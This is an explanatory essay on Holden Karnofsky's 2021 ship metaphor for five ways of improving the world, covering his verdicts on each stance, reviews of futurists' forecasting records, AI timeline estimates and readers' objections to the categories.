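# Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny: Holden Karnofsky's five ways of trying to improve the world

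## What are the five stances, and how does Karnofsky judge them?

Holden Karnofsky posted the essay *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* to his blog, Cold Takes, on 9 November 2021. He compares the world to a ship and sorts attempts to improve it into five stances. People who favour one stance often don't see the others as attempts to improve anything, and he thinks this explains some of the deepest rifts between well-meaning people.

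At the time he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now known as Coefficient Giving. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence. Cold Takes' *About* page (2021) lists both roles and says the opinions are his own. In 2021 he and his colleague Alexander Berger divided Open Philanthropy's work between them. As Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, while Karnofsky kept biosecurity, the risks of advanced AI and other work on the very long-run future. He left in April 2024 and joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky* page.

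Karnofsky assumes his readers know the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. *Find the best ways to help others*, the movement's introductory web page, describes it as both a philosophy and a network of people who practice it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *'Longtermism'* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill reserves the term "strong longtermism" for the bolder claim that it is the top priority.

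The "most important century" is Karnofsky's thesis that advanced AI could speed up science and technology enough to make this century the most consequential in human history. He summarises it in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*. In September 2021, he estimated in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* that the chance of such AI was more than 10% by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

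The ship essay interrupts a series on whether life has improved over the whole of human history. In the opening post, *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky says he is unsatisfied with the charts usually offered as proof that it has, because they start so late. He counted 73 figures in the part of Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* that makes the case for progress. Six begin before 1700, and one before 1300. Such charts can show that recent centuries went well, but not whether life tends to improve whenever people gain knowledge and power or improved only during one short and unusual period. Much of the ship essay depends on that difference.

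### The ship

Karnofsky defines the five stances in two ways, once for the ship and once for the world.

| Stance | On the ship | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing | Reach the current destination faster | Advance science, technology and economic growth, so that people can do more of whatever they want |
| Steering | Head for a better destination | Anticipate future states of the world and act now to reach better ones or avoid worse ones |
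| Anchoring | Keep the ship where it is | Prevent change in general, or return the world to how it was a generation or two ago |
| Equity | Make relations among the people on board fairer | Redistribute resources, advocate for the disadvantaged |
| Mutiny | Challenge the purpose of the ship and its command | Radically challenge the systems that allocate power and resources |

Karnofsky's examples of rowers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, funders of open-ended science such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and much of the global development world, including the World Bank. He says rowing need not be libertarian, since many people credit governments with some of the largest contributions to growth, through research agencies such as DARPA and through public education.

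The most familiar example of steering is work on climate change, which aims to avoid a specific outcome decades away. Longtermists are unusually committed to steering, and Karnofsky's half of Open Philanthropy did this kind of work. He also counts historical Communism as steering, because its leaders said they aimed for a particular utopia. His support for steering depends on whether anyone can now see far enough ahead to act usefully.

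Karnofsky associates anchoring with conservatives, especially social conservatives, though he also sees it elsewhere. Equity includes direct charity; advocacy for women, people of colour and people born in low-income countries; education reform; and the kind of global health research that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation funds. For mutiny, he cites the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, the writer Anand Giridharadas, the Guerrilla Foundation (a funder of radical social movements) and the philanthropist Peter Buffett.

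Karnofsky likes the ship analogy because it doesn't settle which stance is right until someone fills in the details. Rowing is clearly useful on a ship bound for a good port, but on a slave ship it makes things worse, and mutiny is the decent course. The choice depends on the world's default direction, which is where it goes if technology, wealth and power simply keep growing, and on who can change that direction. With the right details, he says, any of the five stances could matter far more than the others.

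The scheme is mainly a tool for finding out what people disagree about. Two people arguing about a tax or a technology may really disagree about whether growing wealth and capability over the last two hundred years did people good and, if so, whether the good came from planning or from pushing ahead blindly. They may also disagree about whether there is some reason to expect the future to break with the past. Karnofsky asks people to state their answers to these questions openly, even if they know only a little history, and to revise them as they learn more. He judges a stance mainly by its track record, and says he gives his own verdicts less to teach the reader than to show where he stands.

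### Rowing

Karnofsky begins his discussion of rowing with reasons to distrust it. Many of its keenest advocates have spent their lives getting rich, and their theory of how to help the world recommends creating wealth. He thinks people drift towards worldviews that justify their past choices, and he does not accuse these advocates of lying.

The logic also has a gap. More wealth and better technology bring less disease, less hunger and more freedom to choose how to live. They also bring environmental damage, new risks of global catastrophe and a pace of change that can unsettle whole communities. People may spend even the time they save on housework competing for status. Karnofsky thinks someone in the year 0 with only these arguments could not have said whether growing wealth and power would make life better.

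That leaves the record. His version of the best case for rowing is "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well."

The series' evidence on the industrial era comes from *Has life gotten better?*, for which Karnofsky listed things that matter to quality of life and went through all the charts on Our World in Data to see how each had changed. Extreme poverty has fallen worldwide since 1820 and child mortality since 1800. Life expectancy has risen since 1870, and literacy since 1800. But obesity has increased since 1975, and deaths from substance use disorders since 1990. Suicide rates have stayed roughly level since 1950. He found no good long-run data on job satisfaction or on whether people find their lives meaningful. The gaps in the data are large, but the improvement in hunger, health, poverty and schooling is hard to dispute.

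The earlier record is less clear. Karnofsky answers the title question of *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* with "Ehhhh". He guesses that life got worse for the average person when farming began, around 10,000 BCE, because settled societies brought formal hierarchy, more slavery and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. There is almost no data for a long stretch after that, but what there is suggests that infant and child mortality stayed flat from about 400 BCE, and height in Europe from about the year 0, until the modern improvement. Yet incomes did rise at some point between the first farms and the year 0, in the sense of bigger buildings, better tools and perhaps richer diets. This is awkward for rowers, because people may have grown richer and more capable for thousands of years without becoming better off.

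Karnofsky does not hold this view very firmly, and he describes what would change his mind. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy near 20 years, compared with roughly 35 for today's hunter-gatherers and for eighteenth-century Sweden. If they are right, health may have been improving slowly through nearly all of history, and he would trust rowing more. If hunter-gatherers were happier than people are now, he could conclude that technology has done more harm than good.

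Karnofsky's chart of quality of life across all of history cannot test whether income, which is what rowing produces, improves lives. He built the chart mostly from income per person, then gave the period before farming a bonus that he calls "somewhat arbitrary".

His verdict on rowing is therefore favourable but limited. Rowing has made life better for the great majority of people over the last two centuries, and he expects this to continue for at least a few more decades, though he does not assume that it always will. He worries about a dramatic acceleration of progress and would approach one with caution. That seems a fair reading of his evidence, because two centuries in which the economy grew by a few per cent a year are weak grounds for predicting what would happen if AI made it grow many times faster.

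Ben West, commenting on the essay in November 2021, thought even this was too generous. He cited Karnofsky's post on the industrial era, where Karnofsky had called the rise of factory farming "a massive negative development" and a serious complication for any story of progress. West thought it was natural to count all sentient beings. He argued that when animals are included, the trend is negative or at best unclear, so projecting it forward is no reason for enthusiasm. West did think the future would probably be good, and objected only to inferring that from the trend.

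Karnofsky replied in January 2022 that he expected factory farming to follow the path of air pollution, which got worse as countries grew richer and then got better. He expected the improvement to come from rising wealth together with plant-based substitutes and, eventually, meat grown without animals. He conceded that this was no longer pure extrapolation from a trend, but he still gave weight to the steady and somewhat mysterious improvement in human lives.

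The concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. The argument from the record was attractive because it didn't require anyone to know why rowing works. To include animals, Karnofsky has to predict what particular technologies will do and how consumers will respond, and those predictions need a separate defence. His reply also describes humans as the population that has been gaining power. Farmed animals have none, so the record may support only the narrower conclusion that growing power is good for those who hold it.

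### Equity

Rowing alone does not explain even the human gains of the last two centuries. Karnofsky finds much of that progress hard to imagine without major efforts to spread wealth and opportunity as well as to create them. He counts civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid as "huge wins". He judges equity's record "very good", thinks many equity projects also make sense on common-sense grounds, and usually supports them.

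He does less to prove this than to prove any of his claims about rowing. The series does show that girls' schooling has been catching up with boys' since 1870, that the gender pay gap has narrowed since 1970, and that the number of countries where homosexuality is legal has grown since 1791. These trends fit his view, but they don't distinguish what campaigners achieved from what rising incomes would have brought anyway. Rowing has the same problem, because the evidence for both stances comes from the same two hundred years.

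Most people accept that those who work on equity mean well and aren't serving their own interests. Critics argue instead that equity work defeats its own purpose, as when a higher minimum wage puts low-paid people out of work, or that it slows growth that would help everyone more. Karnofsky cites *Dead Aid*, Dambisa Moyo's book against aid to Africa, as an example of the argument about growth, but says he chose it for vividness, not quality. He also grants that a more equal society might grow faster and prepare better for the future. He still treats equity as a separate stance because people who aim directly at fairness tend to do different work from people who aim at growth, although some readers doubt this distinction.

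### Anchoring

Karnofsky is unenthusiastic about anchoring mainly because there is little reason to stop or turn back if life has been improving and important improvements are still to come. He especially doubts that the previous generation or two are worth imitating, and he thinks people habitually exaggerate how good the past was.

His other objection is practical. The world has been changing extraordinarily fast for more than 200 years, and he expects this to continue for decades whatever anyone does. He thinks people who ask for stability are mostly asking "for something that just can't be had" and would do better to make the best of the change.

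He does see merit in gradualism, the demand that changes to policy and society come in small steps so that people can correct mistakes along the way. But he thinks nearly all such changes in developed countries are already gradual, so he doesn't want a stronger anchoring force. This is compatible with his claim about extraordinary speed if technology and the economy change fast while laws and institutions change slowly. But then slow institutions may be part of the problem, a possibility Karnofsky does not discuss.

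He allows one possible exception, the "caution" frame for the most important century, which Cold Takes contrasts with a "competition" frame. In the caution frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing advanced AI too quickly or carelessly, so governments and companies should build trust, hold back some investment and think before they publish research, to gain time for making AI systems safe. People who think in terms of competition care more about which country or company develops advanced AI first, and often want to speed up. Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, partly because it is more exciting and lucrative. The same worry makes him cautious about a sudden acceleration in rowing.

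### Mutiny

Mutineers start from roughly the opposite premise to rowers. They think the system is broken or the wrong people run it, so extra wealth and technology will make things worse, or at least no better, and it is more useful to change how power works. They differ from steerers in focusing on who commands the ship rather than where it is going.

The argument often appears as a criticism of philanthropy. The Guerrilla Foundation faults effective altruists for not questioning the power relations behind the problems they treat. Žižek compares rich philanthropists to a laxative made of chocolate, a remedy that contains the cause of the complaint. Karnofsky says that of all five stances this is the one he is least satisfied he understands, because people who call for changing the system seem to mean different things:

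- Some want a tangible revolution, such as the abolition of private property.
- Some want much more redistribution of wealth, which he would file under equity. His example is Ibram X. Kendi's *How to Be an Antiracist*, which condemns capitalism but speaks well of Elizabeth Warren, a senator who calls herself a capitalist.
- Some are expressing an attitude, with no distinctive programme attached. He quotes a socialist who says that what unites socialists is anger at unequal power, more than any clear plan for an economy.

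Karnofsky uses "mutiny" only for revolution. He argues that it makes sense to condemn profiting from capitalism and then giving the money away only if the goal is revolution, because a hedge fund manager who gives to charity is not obviously working against redistribution or solidarity with the poor. Karnofsky sympathises with both and would like to see dramatically more redistribution.

Karnofsky rejects revolution for several reasons. Apart from socialist and Marxist plans, which he does not support, he has heard few specific proposals for what would replace the present system. He agrees with Rob Wiblin, a fellow effective altruist, that sudden, dramatic changes have usually turned out worse than gradual ones. He also does not accept that capitalism is the root cause of global poverty, because nearly all humans were poor until recently and he sees poverty as the condition everyone started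 from.

Karnofsky's complaint that mutineers lack proposals depends on how hard he has looked for them, and he admits that his understanding is limited. His point about poverty is stronger, although a mutineer could find support in Karnofsky's own account of history. If average lives did get worse when hierarchy and slavery spread with farming, then the way people organise power can do enormous harm for a very long time. It is also unclear how many people count as mutineers if mutiny means revolution. Buffett, who calls for "a new operating system", has also said that he is not asking for an end to capitalism.

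### The grid of political worldviews

Karnofsky then sorts familiar political positions by whether they are for or against each of three stances: rowing, equity and mutiny. This gives eight possible combinations, and he names six.

| Rowing | Equity | Mutiny | Karnofsky's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Extreme Marxists |
| No | Yes | Yes | The radical left |
| No | Yes | No | The less radical left, still sceptical of markets and growth |
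| No | No | No | Many conservatives ("anchoring") |
| Yes | No | No | Libertarians, economic conservatives |
| Yes | Yes | No | "Neoliberals", the "pro-market left" |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Equity in this scheme means making things fairer within the existing order, which a revolutionary can regard as helping to preserve that order. This may explain the row for extreme Marxists, which looks odd at first because they might be expected to want equality. Žižek makes a similar argument when he attacks philanthropists who fix the system's lesser faults.

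In the table, libertarians and the pro-market left disagree only about equity, so they can argue about how much to redistribute while agreeing that growth is good. Extreme Marxists and the pro-market left give opposite answers to all three questions. So do libertarians and the radical left, which may be why their arguments rarely make progress. Karnofsky's own verdicts put him on the pro-market left, though he says yes to rowing with reservations.

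Steering has no column because Karnofsky considers it mostly independent of the other three and usually absent from political debate. A libertarian or a socialist could support steering without changing any other answer. Adding a column for it would double the combinations to sixteen, and most of the new ones would describe very few people. Anchoring is a row because Karnofsky thinks it is mostly incompatible with the other stances, so a person who wants things to stay as they are will tend to answer no to growth, redistribution and revolution.

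Both unlabelled combinations favour rowing and mutiny. Karnofsky thinks such views exist but calls them fairly obscure. The people he has met who lean that way believe progress is slowing because the culture has become "broken and toxic", and that the only way to restore progress is to rebuild institutions almost from scratch.

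## Can the future be foreseen well enough to steer?

Karnofsky's enthusiasm for steering needs some explaining, because he judges a stance mainly by its record and thinks steering has a poor one. His answer, in the ship essay on Cold Takes, is that circumstances have changed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Past attempts at steering achieved little. Historical Communism is the most embarrassing case. Karnofsky also knows of few cases, if any, in which people foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years away and intervened successfully.
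2. The main trouble was poor visibility. The ship was "out on the open sea", where rowing works better than steering.
3. People can now see some of the most consequential events coming. Climate change and advanced AI are both highly likely this century, and their effects would be large enough to justify acting early.
4. People who forecast the long-run future today do it more rigorously than their predecessors did.
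5. Few people think in terms of steering, although it has become more feasible.

Karnofsky concludes that the world is approaching some major crossroads and that, if he is right, "focusing on rowing to the exclusion of steering is a real missed opportunity". This conclusion is modest, since someone could accept it and still put most of their effort into rowing or equity.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. If steering failed because the plans were bad, or because other people reacted in ways the planners hadn't expected, better visibility won't make it work. Karnofsky also assumes, without saying so, that people who see an event coming can usually find something useful to do about it. He concedes that longtermists should think harder about the limits of steering and about which interventions are likely to work.

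His main example of the method is differential technological development. Most people, he says, are for or against scientific progress as a whole, while longtermists often prefer to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, at least until something exists that makes them safer. For example, a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, so it would be better to have quantum-resistant encryption first. People can want this without opposing quantum computing or knowing when such a machine will arrive, but they have to be right about which technology is dangerous, what would protect against it, and whether anyone can change the order in which the two appear.

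### Scoring old predictions

Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, leaving aside those who became famous because they got some big things right. Karnofsky tried to find out in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022). He asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction" and looked up who they were. All three had thought a good deal about future technology but were famous for their stories. Arb scored only their nonfiction.

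Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions by computer and by hand. The scorers recorded each prediction's time horizon, whether it had come true, and whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture. They also rated its difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

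| | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) | Difficult, technology only, definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

These figures leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or as near misses. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were almost trivial, such as that there would be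 no time travel.

Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and says one could call them collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". (In his text, he puts Heinlein's hit rate closer to 35% than the table does.) Gavin Leech of Arb reached much the same verdict in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (2022), writing that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

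Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Getting half of one's predictions right could be remarkable or no better than tossing a coin, depending on how hard the predictions were. The difficulty ratings help a little, but the scorers had to guess, decades later, what would have seemed obvious when the predictions were made.

He argues that people should take the most important century seriously if forecasts about AI have even some chance of being as good as Asimov's. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to investigate, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to steer. A reader of Asimov in 1964 could not have known which half of the predictions to act on, and hovering vehicles would have seemed as worth preparing for as smartphones.

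Forecasters have often made this worse by sounding too sure. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, thought the pair had written as though they were 90 to 95% confident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks they still made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

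The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion in 2022. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score or had written mostly about dates still to come. One of Kurzweil's failed predictions started from an inaccurate figure. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He assumed that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, when the American figure was about 0.2.

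Luu blames these results on a few habits. The futurists applied one or two big ideas to every subject, trusted exponential curves to continue, had only a "cocktail party" understanding of the details and rarely reviewed their mistakes. People with deep knowledge of their field did better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. However, Luu picked these successes from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. Expertise plausibly helps, but a sample chosen this way can't show how much.

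The two reviews disagree partly because they cover different people. Arb scored novelists who also wrote about the future, while Luu scored people known for predicting it, who often had a theory to promote. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above his futurists after a correction for near misses.

The grading also differed. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, whereas Karnofsky drops it from the calculation. Even if every ambiguous prediction and near miss counted as wrong, Asimov would still score 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%. Vague predictions are a bigger problem. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a remark that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, and a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Luu would have left both unscored, because no outcome could have proved them wrong.

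Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles on Arb's scale. After Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together, the model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions both had identified. Ten predictions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the differences show that a hit rate depends considerably on the grader's judgement.

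Kurzweil is the only futurist both reviews cover. Karnofsky rates his record between "mediocre" and "fine", based on two projects in which volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions. In the second, which covered predictions for 2019, volunteers chose false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true. Using the same data, Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 were closest to "true". He accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly treating the evidence as more favorable to his argument than it is.

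Luu has the stronger argument about scoring, since a prediction too vague to be proved wrong is of little use to anyone choosing a course. But his review doesn't show that long-range foresight is impossible. He notes that in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out, and suggests that some questions are easier than the ones Tetlock asked. In 1980 someone could sensibly have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, while the Arab Spring depended on a series of unpredictable coincidences. Climate change and AI progress are more like the trend in computers, which supports Karnofsky's third premise.

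### The AI forecasts of 2021

Karnofsky's fourth premise, about rigour, rests largely on forecasts of AI. He contrasts the Big Three's casual remarks with surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and with reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. He and the reports' authors had generally done calibration training, which is practice at matching one's stated confidence to how often one is right.

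Luu thinks much of this is for show. He mainly criticizes Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when someone could afford it. According to Luu, the report's model gives a probability of transformative AI anywhere from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing is assumed to become after 2025, and nobody with deep expertise in computer hardware had estimated that price drop. A stated probability doesn't help if it depends mostly on a guess.

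In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky combined Bio Anchors with several other approaches. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
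| Time and money invested in AI so far | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds |

Karnofsky acknowledged that these numbers had little expert agreement behind them. Action on climate change had a robust consensus in its favour, while AI forecasting barely existed as a field, so in 2021 people could foresee one of his two examples much more clearly than the other. He argued against waiting for a consensus on AI, partly because every extra year of preparation was valuable and partly because a bold public claim might attract the experts who could refute it.

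By 2026 AI had progressed much faster than most of these estimates implied. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the current boom and seeing that models would keep improving as they got larger. But he writes that her central date, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". The dates now discussed mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later ones come mostly from people who expect the current approach to fail.

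Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing, which was the number Luu distrusted. Her large error was about algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more from the same hardware. She assumed a rate of about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, but the real figure was about 200%. Luu was right that a single poorly supported input could throw off the whole forecast, though he picked the wrong one.

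Karnofsky's probabilities have held up better than a single date would have, because he always allowed for an early arrival. Still, his figure of more than 10% by 2036 now looks much too low, since 2036 falls near the middle of the range Alexander describes. Karnofsky identified the right development to watch years before most people took it seriously, and put its likely arrival too late, perhaps by decades. That is good evidence for his third premise, but it is also a serious mistake for a steerer, because anyone who planned around 2060 may have had far less time than they thought.

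AI also remains hard to predict in detail. The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded ten forecasts from the year before and recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Specific events were difficult to predict even over one year, a period short enough to rule out most surprises about the general direction.

### From foresight to useful action

People concerned about AI have long worried about whether foreseeing a problem is enough to know how to act on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, once commissioned a project to develop an objection to its own mission. As *Can we know what to do about AI?* explains, the objection was that even if AI is fairly likely to arrive later this century, nobody can know what to do about it so far in advance.

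A reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum used Communism to make a similar point. Marx feared, not unreasonably, that unreformed capitalism would impoverish everyone except the richest. The labour movement, which socialists and communists helped to inspire, may be one reason this didn't happen. But the people who tried to build an ideal system were too certain of their vision, and the attempt went disastrously wrong. On this account, it is easier to foresee a problem than to avoid it without causing others.

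If that is right, Karnofsky's second premise is doubtful, because his most embarrassing example failed more from poor design than from poor foresight. Foreseeing AI more clearly would not prevent the same kind of mistake.

The reply recommends narrow and concrete aims. Campaigns against slavery and for women's rights and civil rights did better than grand theories of society, and preparing for pandemics seems less likely to backfire than trying to direct humanity's whole future. The advice is sensible, but the examples support steering less than they appear to. Abolitionists were fighting an existing injustice, which Karnofsky would probably call equity. The author also admits to a selection effect, since movements that misjudge the future tend to disappear.

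Forecasters also neglect what other people will do, according to the reply. Someone who underestimates how hard others will work on climate change, for example, may put money into it that would have done more good elsewhere. The physicist Leó Szilárd is the best case of early action in *Examples of early action on risks*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and in 1936 persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. He later urged other physicists to withhold their findings from Germany.

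Szilárd foresaw the physics extraordinarily well, but he was much worse at predicting what Germany would do with it. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs, and suggested that America pursue them. Germany never came close. The United States had a bomb six years later, and Szilárd had helped create the kind of weapon he feared.

AI Impacts then looked for more cases like Szilárd's. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 leads, with about half an hour of research on each. The group wanted cases where people had acted decades ahead on a severe, complex and unfamiliar problem, when scientists were not widely concerned about it and there was no feedback on whether the effort was working. It gave the most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. It found no clear example, and none of the new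 cases scored as high as Szilárd's 7.24 out of 10.

Six cases seemed to deserve more study. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11. Alexander Fleming warned about it in his 1945 Nobel lecture, but it became a serious problem anyway, so it is a better example of foresight than of successful steering. Work on encryption that resists quantum computers scored 6.80. It fits the forum reply's advice well because both the threat and the remedy are specific.

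The survey is weaker evidence against steering than its main finding suggests. Half an hour per case is very little time, and AI Impacts chose its criteria to match the supposed difficulties of AI risk. Most work on climate change would fail them, because scientists broadly support it and can measure its results. The ozone layer, which someone had suggested to Karnofsky as a success for steering, was not among the 20 leads. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, but scientists could measure the damage along the way. The ozone case therefore suggests that early action can work when people can check their progress, but doesn't show whether it can work otherwise.

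The cases AI Impacts studied offered more feedback than the researchers had expected. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, drew on experience of earlier hurricanes, and Switzerland planned its wartime defences by watching other countries fight. The researchers could not decide whether this meant people working on AI risk would also get useful feedback, or that AI was unusual in offering so little.

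The prospect of foreseeing the future well enough to steer looks more hopeful now than it did in 2020, because researchers can test powerful AI systems rather than imagine them. But the rapid progress that produced these systems has also left less time to act on the results. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd thinks a significant slowdown in AI development is unlikely at present, though he expects political support for one to grow. He argues that even one extra year could reduce the risks considerably if it came just as AI became able to speed up its own development. He wants people to work out now how such a delay would operate and start building a coalition for it, which they can do without knowing when AI will reach that point.

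## Are these the right five categories?

Readers objected to Karnofsky's five categories as well as to his judgments of them. Any short list leaves something out, but an omission is a serious problem only if it hides a disagreement the categories should reveal, or leads Karnofsky to reject an idea for reasons that don't apply to it.

### Maintenance

The journalist Ezra Klein responded to the essay in an online thread by proposing another category, maintenance, which means repairing both the ship and the crew's ability to make decisions. His examples were democracy and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions).

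Maintaining institutions doesn't fit well under rowing or anchoring. Repairing governments might count as rowing, since competent governments help economies grow, but people defend free elections whether or not elections raise growth. Protecting democracy might count as anchoring because it preserves something, but a civil service that can no longer get a railway built needs a lot of change. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky keeps equity apart from rowing because the people working on it have a different "proximate goal". By that test, maintenance deserves its own category.

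A sixth category for keeping the ship afloat might be useless if everyone wanted to do that, but people disagree a good deal about whether existing institutions are worth repairing. One reader asked Karnofsky where he would put Brexit and Donald Trump's presidency, which the reader thought came more from a grievance against the system than from any idea of a better one. Libertarians and socialists who defend courts and elections against such movements have something important in common that Karnofsky's grid of political worldviews doesn't show, and the sixth category would fill that gap.

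Klein also argued that the five stances are questions every worldview has to answer, rather than rival camps. Everyone needs some view about how fast the ship should go, where it should head, what it should keep, how the people on board should treat one another and who should be in command. Karnofsky already treats the stances partly this way, since his grid combines them and he favours rowing, steering and equity. But the grid allows only yes or no for each stance, so it cannot show his own reservations about rowing.

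Klein's reading of the scheme is better for describing what people believe, but it is less useful to a funder with a fixed budget, who still has to decide which question matters most.

### Is equity a form of steering?

Another reader did not see why equity was separate from steering, since redistribution changes the ship's path if the present one leads to unfair outcomes.

Karnofsky's best answer is in his reply to someone else who asked where to put organisations that only try to reduce pain, such as One Step for Animals. He thought of them as equity, admitted that his wording hadn't made this clear, and suggested broadening the definition to "improving the day-to-day lives of the people on the ship", regardless of where it is going or who decides that.

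The broader definition of equity covers the simplest cases, such as someone who gives cash to a poor family and needs no opinion about the year 2100. But economic growth also improves daily life, so this definition makes equity overlap with rowing, and it no longer mentions fairness.

Large-scale redistribution is harder to classify. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) asked whether rich countries have reason to reduce income inequality over three periods. Their argument for the next 50 years is mostly about daily life, which makes it an equity argument in Karnofsky's sense. Doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000, so a dollar does about eight times as much good in the poorer household.

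They argue that, in the very long run, inequality could increase existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Rich people may capture political institutions and use them for short-term ends. Inequality also tends to reduce the trust that governments need to provide public goods, and it may worsen the political polarisation that makes conflict more likely. Someone who supports a redistributive tax for these reasons is steering, even if someone focused on equity would support the same tax.

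The long-run argument rests on weak evidence, and Schmidt and Juijn call it somewhat speculative. They cite a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives, but any two things that rise together for decades will be highly correlated. Schmidt and Juijn accept that polarisation may increase inequality, rather than the reverse. They also don't claim that reducing inequality is the most effective way to protect the future. Robeyns (2025) goes further in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, arguing that humanity cannot get much closer to ecologically sustainable development without tackling inequality.

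The objection doesn't depend on whether these arguments succeed. Karnofsky says work aimed at equity tends to look different from work aimed at steering, but here the two look identical. His boundary separates people's reasons better than their projects. That is acceptable in a tool for understanding disagreements, because two people who support the same tax for different reasons may disagree about it after seeing new evidence. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to sort charities or budgets into the five categories.

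### Slowing down

Karnofsky's definition of anchoring combines wanting to prevent change with wanting to go back a generation or two. Larks, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people may also want to slow down because danger is near, just as drivers often brake before they know exactly what has gone wrong. Karnofsky thinks steering has become more valuable because large hazards are now visible. Larks argued that such hazards are also a reason to slow down, even if full speed was right earlier.

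Samuel Knoche replied by asking what the driver should do if a dragon is chasing the car. If the ship is taking on water and people on the lower decks are drowning, he wrote, the crew should hurry to land. If the people steering are heading blindly for the icebergs, mutiny may be worth considering. He concluded that the metaphor isn't very informative until people understand the world they live in.

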